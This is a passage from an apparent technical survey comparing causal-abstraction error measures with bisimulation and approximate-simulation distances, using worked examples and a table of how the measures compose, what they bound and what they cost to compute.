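The gap can reach its maximum. For the two drug models that no randomized trial can tell apart, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, because any matching of patient types that is correct without the drug is incorrect with it.

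The left side can also depend on irrelevant details. Suppose we add a fair coin to the contexts of the low-level drug model and let nothing depend on it. The matching can now use one pairing of patient types when the coin lands heads and the opposite pairing when it lands tails. Each pairing is right for one treatment and wrong for the other, so the average error is 1/2 under both treatments, and adding the coin has reduced the error from 1 to 1/2.

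The two sides are equal if the high-level model is deterministic and has only one context, because a random outcome and a fixed prediction have only one coupling. Méloux and colleagues test only deterministic high-level models. Their definition allows comparing either individual runs with matched noise or only the distributions of outcomes. They compare distributions for their gas simulation, whose implementation has no rule for matching the noise. Saharsh and colleagues similarly relate the random state of a noisy system to a fixed state of its noise-free version, so they don't have to choose a coupling either.

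The stricter error matters when someone uses a model to make decisions about individuals. In the smoking simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, the two models tuned for consistency assigned 60.7 and 60.0 percent of people a health index of 1 when nobody smoked. If someone used this index to decide who gets further tests, both models would select almost the same number of people. But they might select different people, and could disagree about as many as 79 percent of individuals. Zennaro and colleagues note that their measures support fairness only in this statistical sense.

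The bisimulation distance for decision processes also uses a separately chosen coupling for each action, so it can't show whether the same individual would have had a different outcome under another action.

### What each approach fixes in advance

A modeler who uses bisimulation chooses labels or rewards, and the distance then determines which states are similar enough to merge. In causal abstraction, she chooses the abstraction map τ, the allowed interventions and usually a metric on high-level states, and the error measures how well these choices work.

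These approaches can simplify the same network differently. In the shapes task, suppose only the final answer has a label. Bisimulation then merges the state in which both pairs match with the state in which neither does, since both lead to "true". The resulting smaller model no longer contains Y₁ and Y₂ as separate variables. A causal abstraction can keep them separate because the modeler can choose a map that records both.

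If interventions are added as actions, bisimulation also distinguishes the two states, because they respond differently to the same action. Setting Y₁ to true changes nothing when both pairs match, so the answer stays "true", but when neither pair matches it makes Y₁ and Y₂ differ, and the answer becomes "false".

The choice of reward matters for the same reason. The standard bisimulation metric takes the reward function and the discount factor as given. A distance based on fuel use may merge two routes that take different amounts of time, and a modeler who later cares about time must compute a new distance.

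The two approaches also match actions differently. Lax bisimulation, which Taylor and coworkers introduced in 2008 and Rosas reviews, can match an action in one state with a different action in another. For example, suppose a robot must reach the middle of a corridor. Lax bisimulation can treat mirror-image positions as equivalent by matching "left" in one with "right" in the other. A causal abstraction that keeps only the distance to the middle can't translate "move right" this way. Its map ω must give each intervention the same translation in every state, but moving right reduces the distance on one side and increases it on the other.

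For approximate simulation, the modeler must also choose a direction. *$S^3$* (2026) studies abstract models in which each state stands for a region of the real system's states. Its forward error measures how well the abstract model can follow the real system, and its reverse error measures how well the real system can follow the abstract model. If the regions cover all real states, an abstract model that allows every possible move can follow anything, so its forward error is zero. Its reverse error is large because the real system can't make all those moves. Similarly, the one-state causal model has zero consistency error but predicts nothing.

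### The main measures compared

In the table, e and e′ are the errors of two successive abstractions, and $e_k$ is the local error of layer k. "Along layers" assumes that each variable represents a whole layer state.

| Measure | Adds across levels? | Adds along layers? | Behavior it bounds | Main conditions | Cost to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted bisimulation distance | Yes | At most the sum of the total variation errors | All properties in its logic, including eventual outcomes | Accurate probabilities, because the distance can jump | Polynomial time; minutes for about 100 states |
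| Discounted bisimulation distance | Yes | Yes, with less weight on later layers | Discounted rewards | Must not discount more steeply than the agent does | Polynomial time; a fixed number of rounds gives any chosen accuracy |
| ε-bisimulation | Yes | At most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for n layers | Properties with a deadline | ε well below 1 divided by the number of steps | Polynomial time, but with a high power of the number of states |
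| Approximate simulation | Yes | Total stays bounded if old errors shrink fast enough | Gap between outputs at every step | Each move needs a matching move | Single transitions suffice to check a proposed simulation function |
| Worst-case causal error (2019) | At most Ke + e′, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the second map | Yes, after multiplying by later Lipschitz constants | Every allowed intervention and context | Chosen τ, metric and interventions | All interventions in all contexts, plus a search for the best matching |
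| Jensen–Shannon error | Yes | Yes | Probabilities of high-level events, within 1.18 times the error | Explicit choice of how to carry out interventions | Up to 59,049 interventions for ten variables with two values each |
| Average causal error | Yes, if the intervention distributions are compatible | Yes, after multiplying by later Lipschitz constants | Average behavior under the tested interventions | Tests must resemble later use | About 3/p samples to find a fault with frequency p |
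| Share of failed activation swaps | Yes, if the swaps correspond | No, because it compares only final outputs | Average success on the tested swaps | Limits on the alignment map | Samples of network runs |
| Output gap between two networks (Xiang and Shao) | Yes, for the same inputs | Not needed, because it covers the whole network | Largest output difference on a set of inputs | A fixed set of inputs | Reachability analysis of both networks together |
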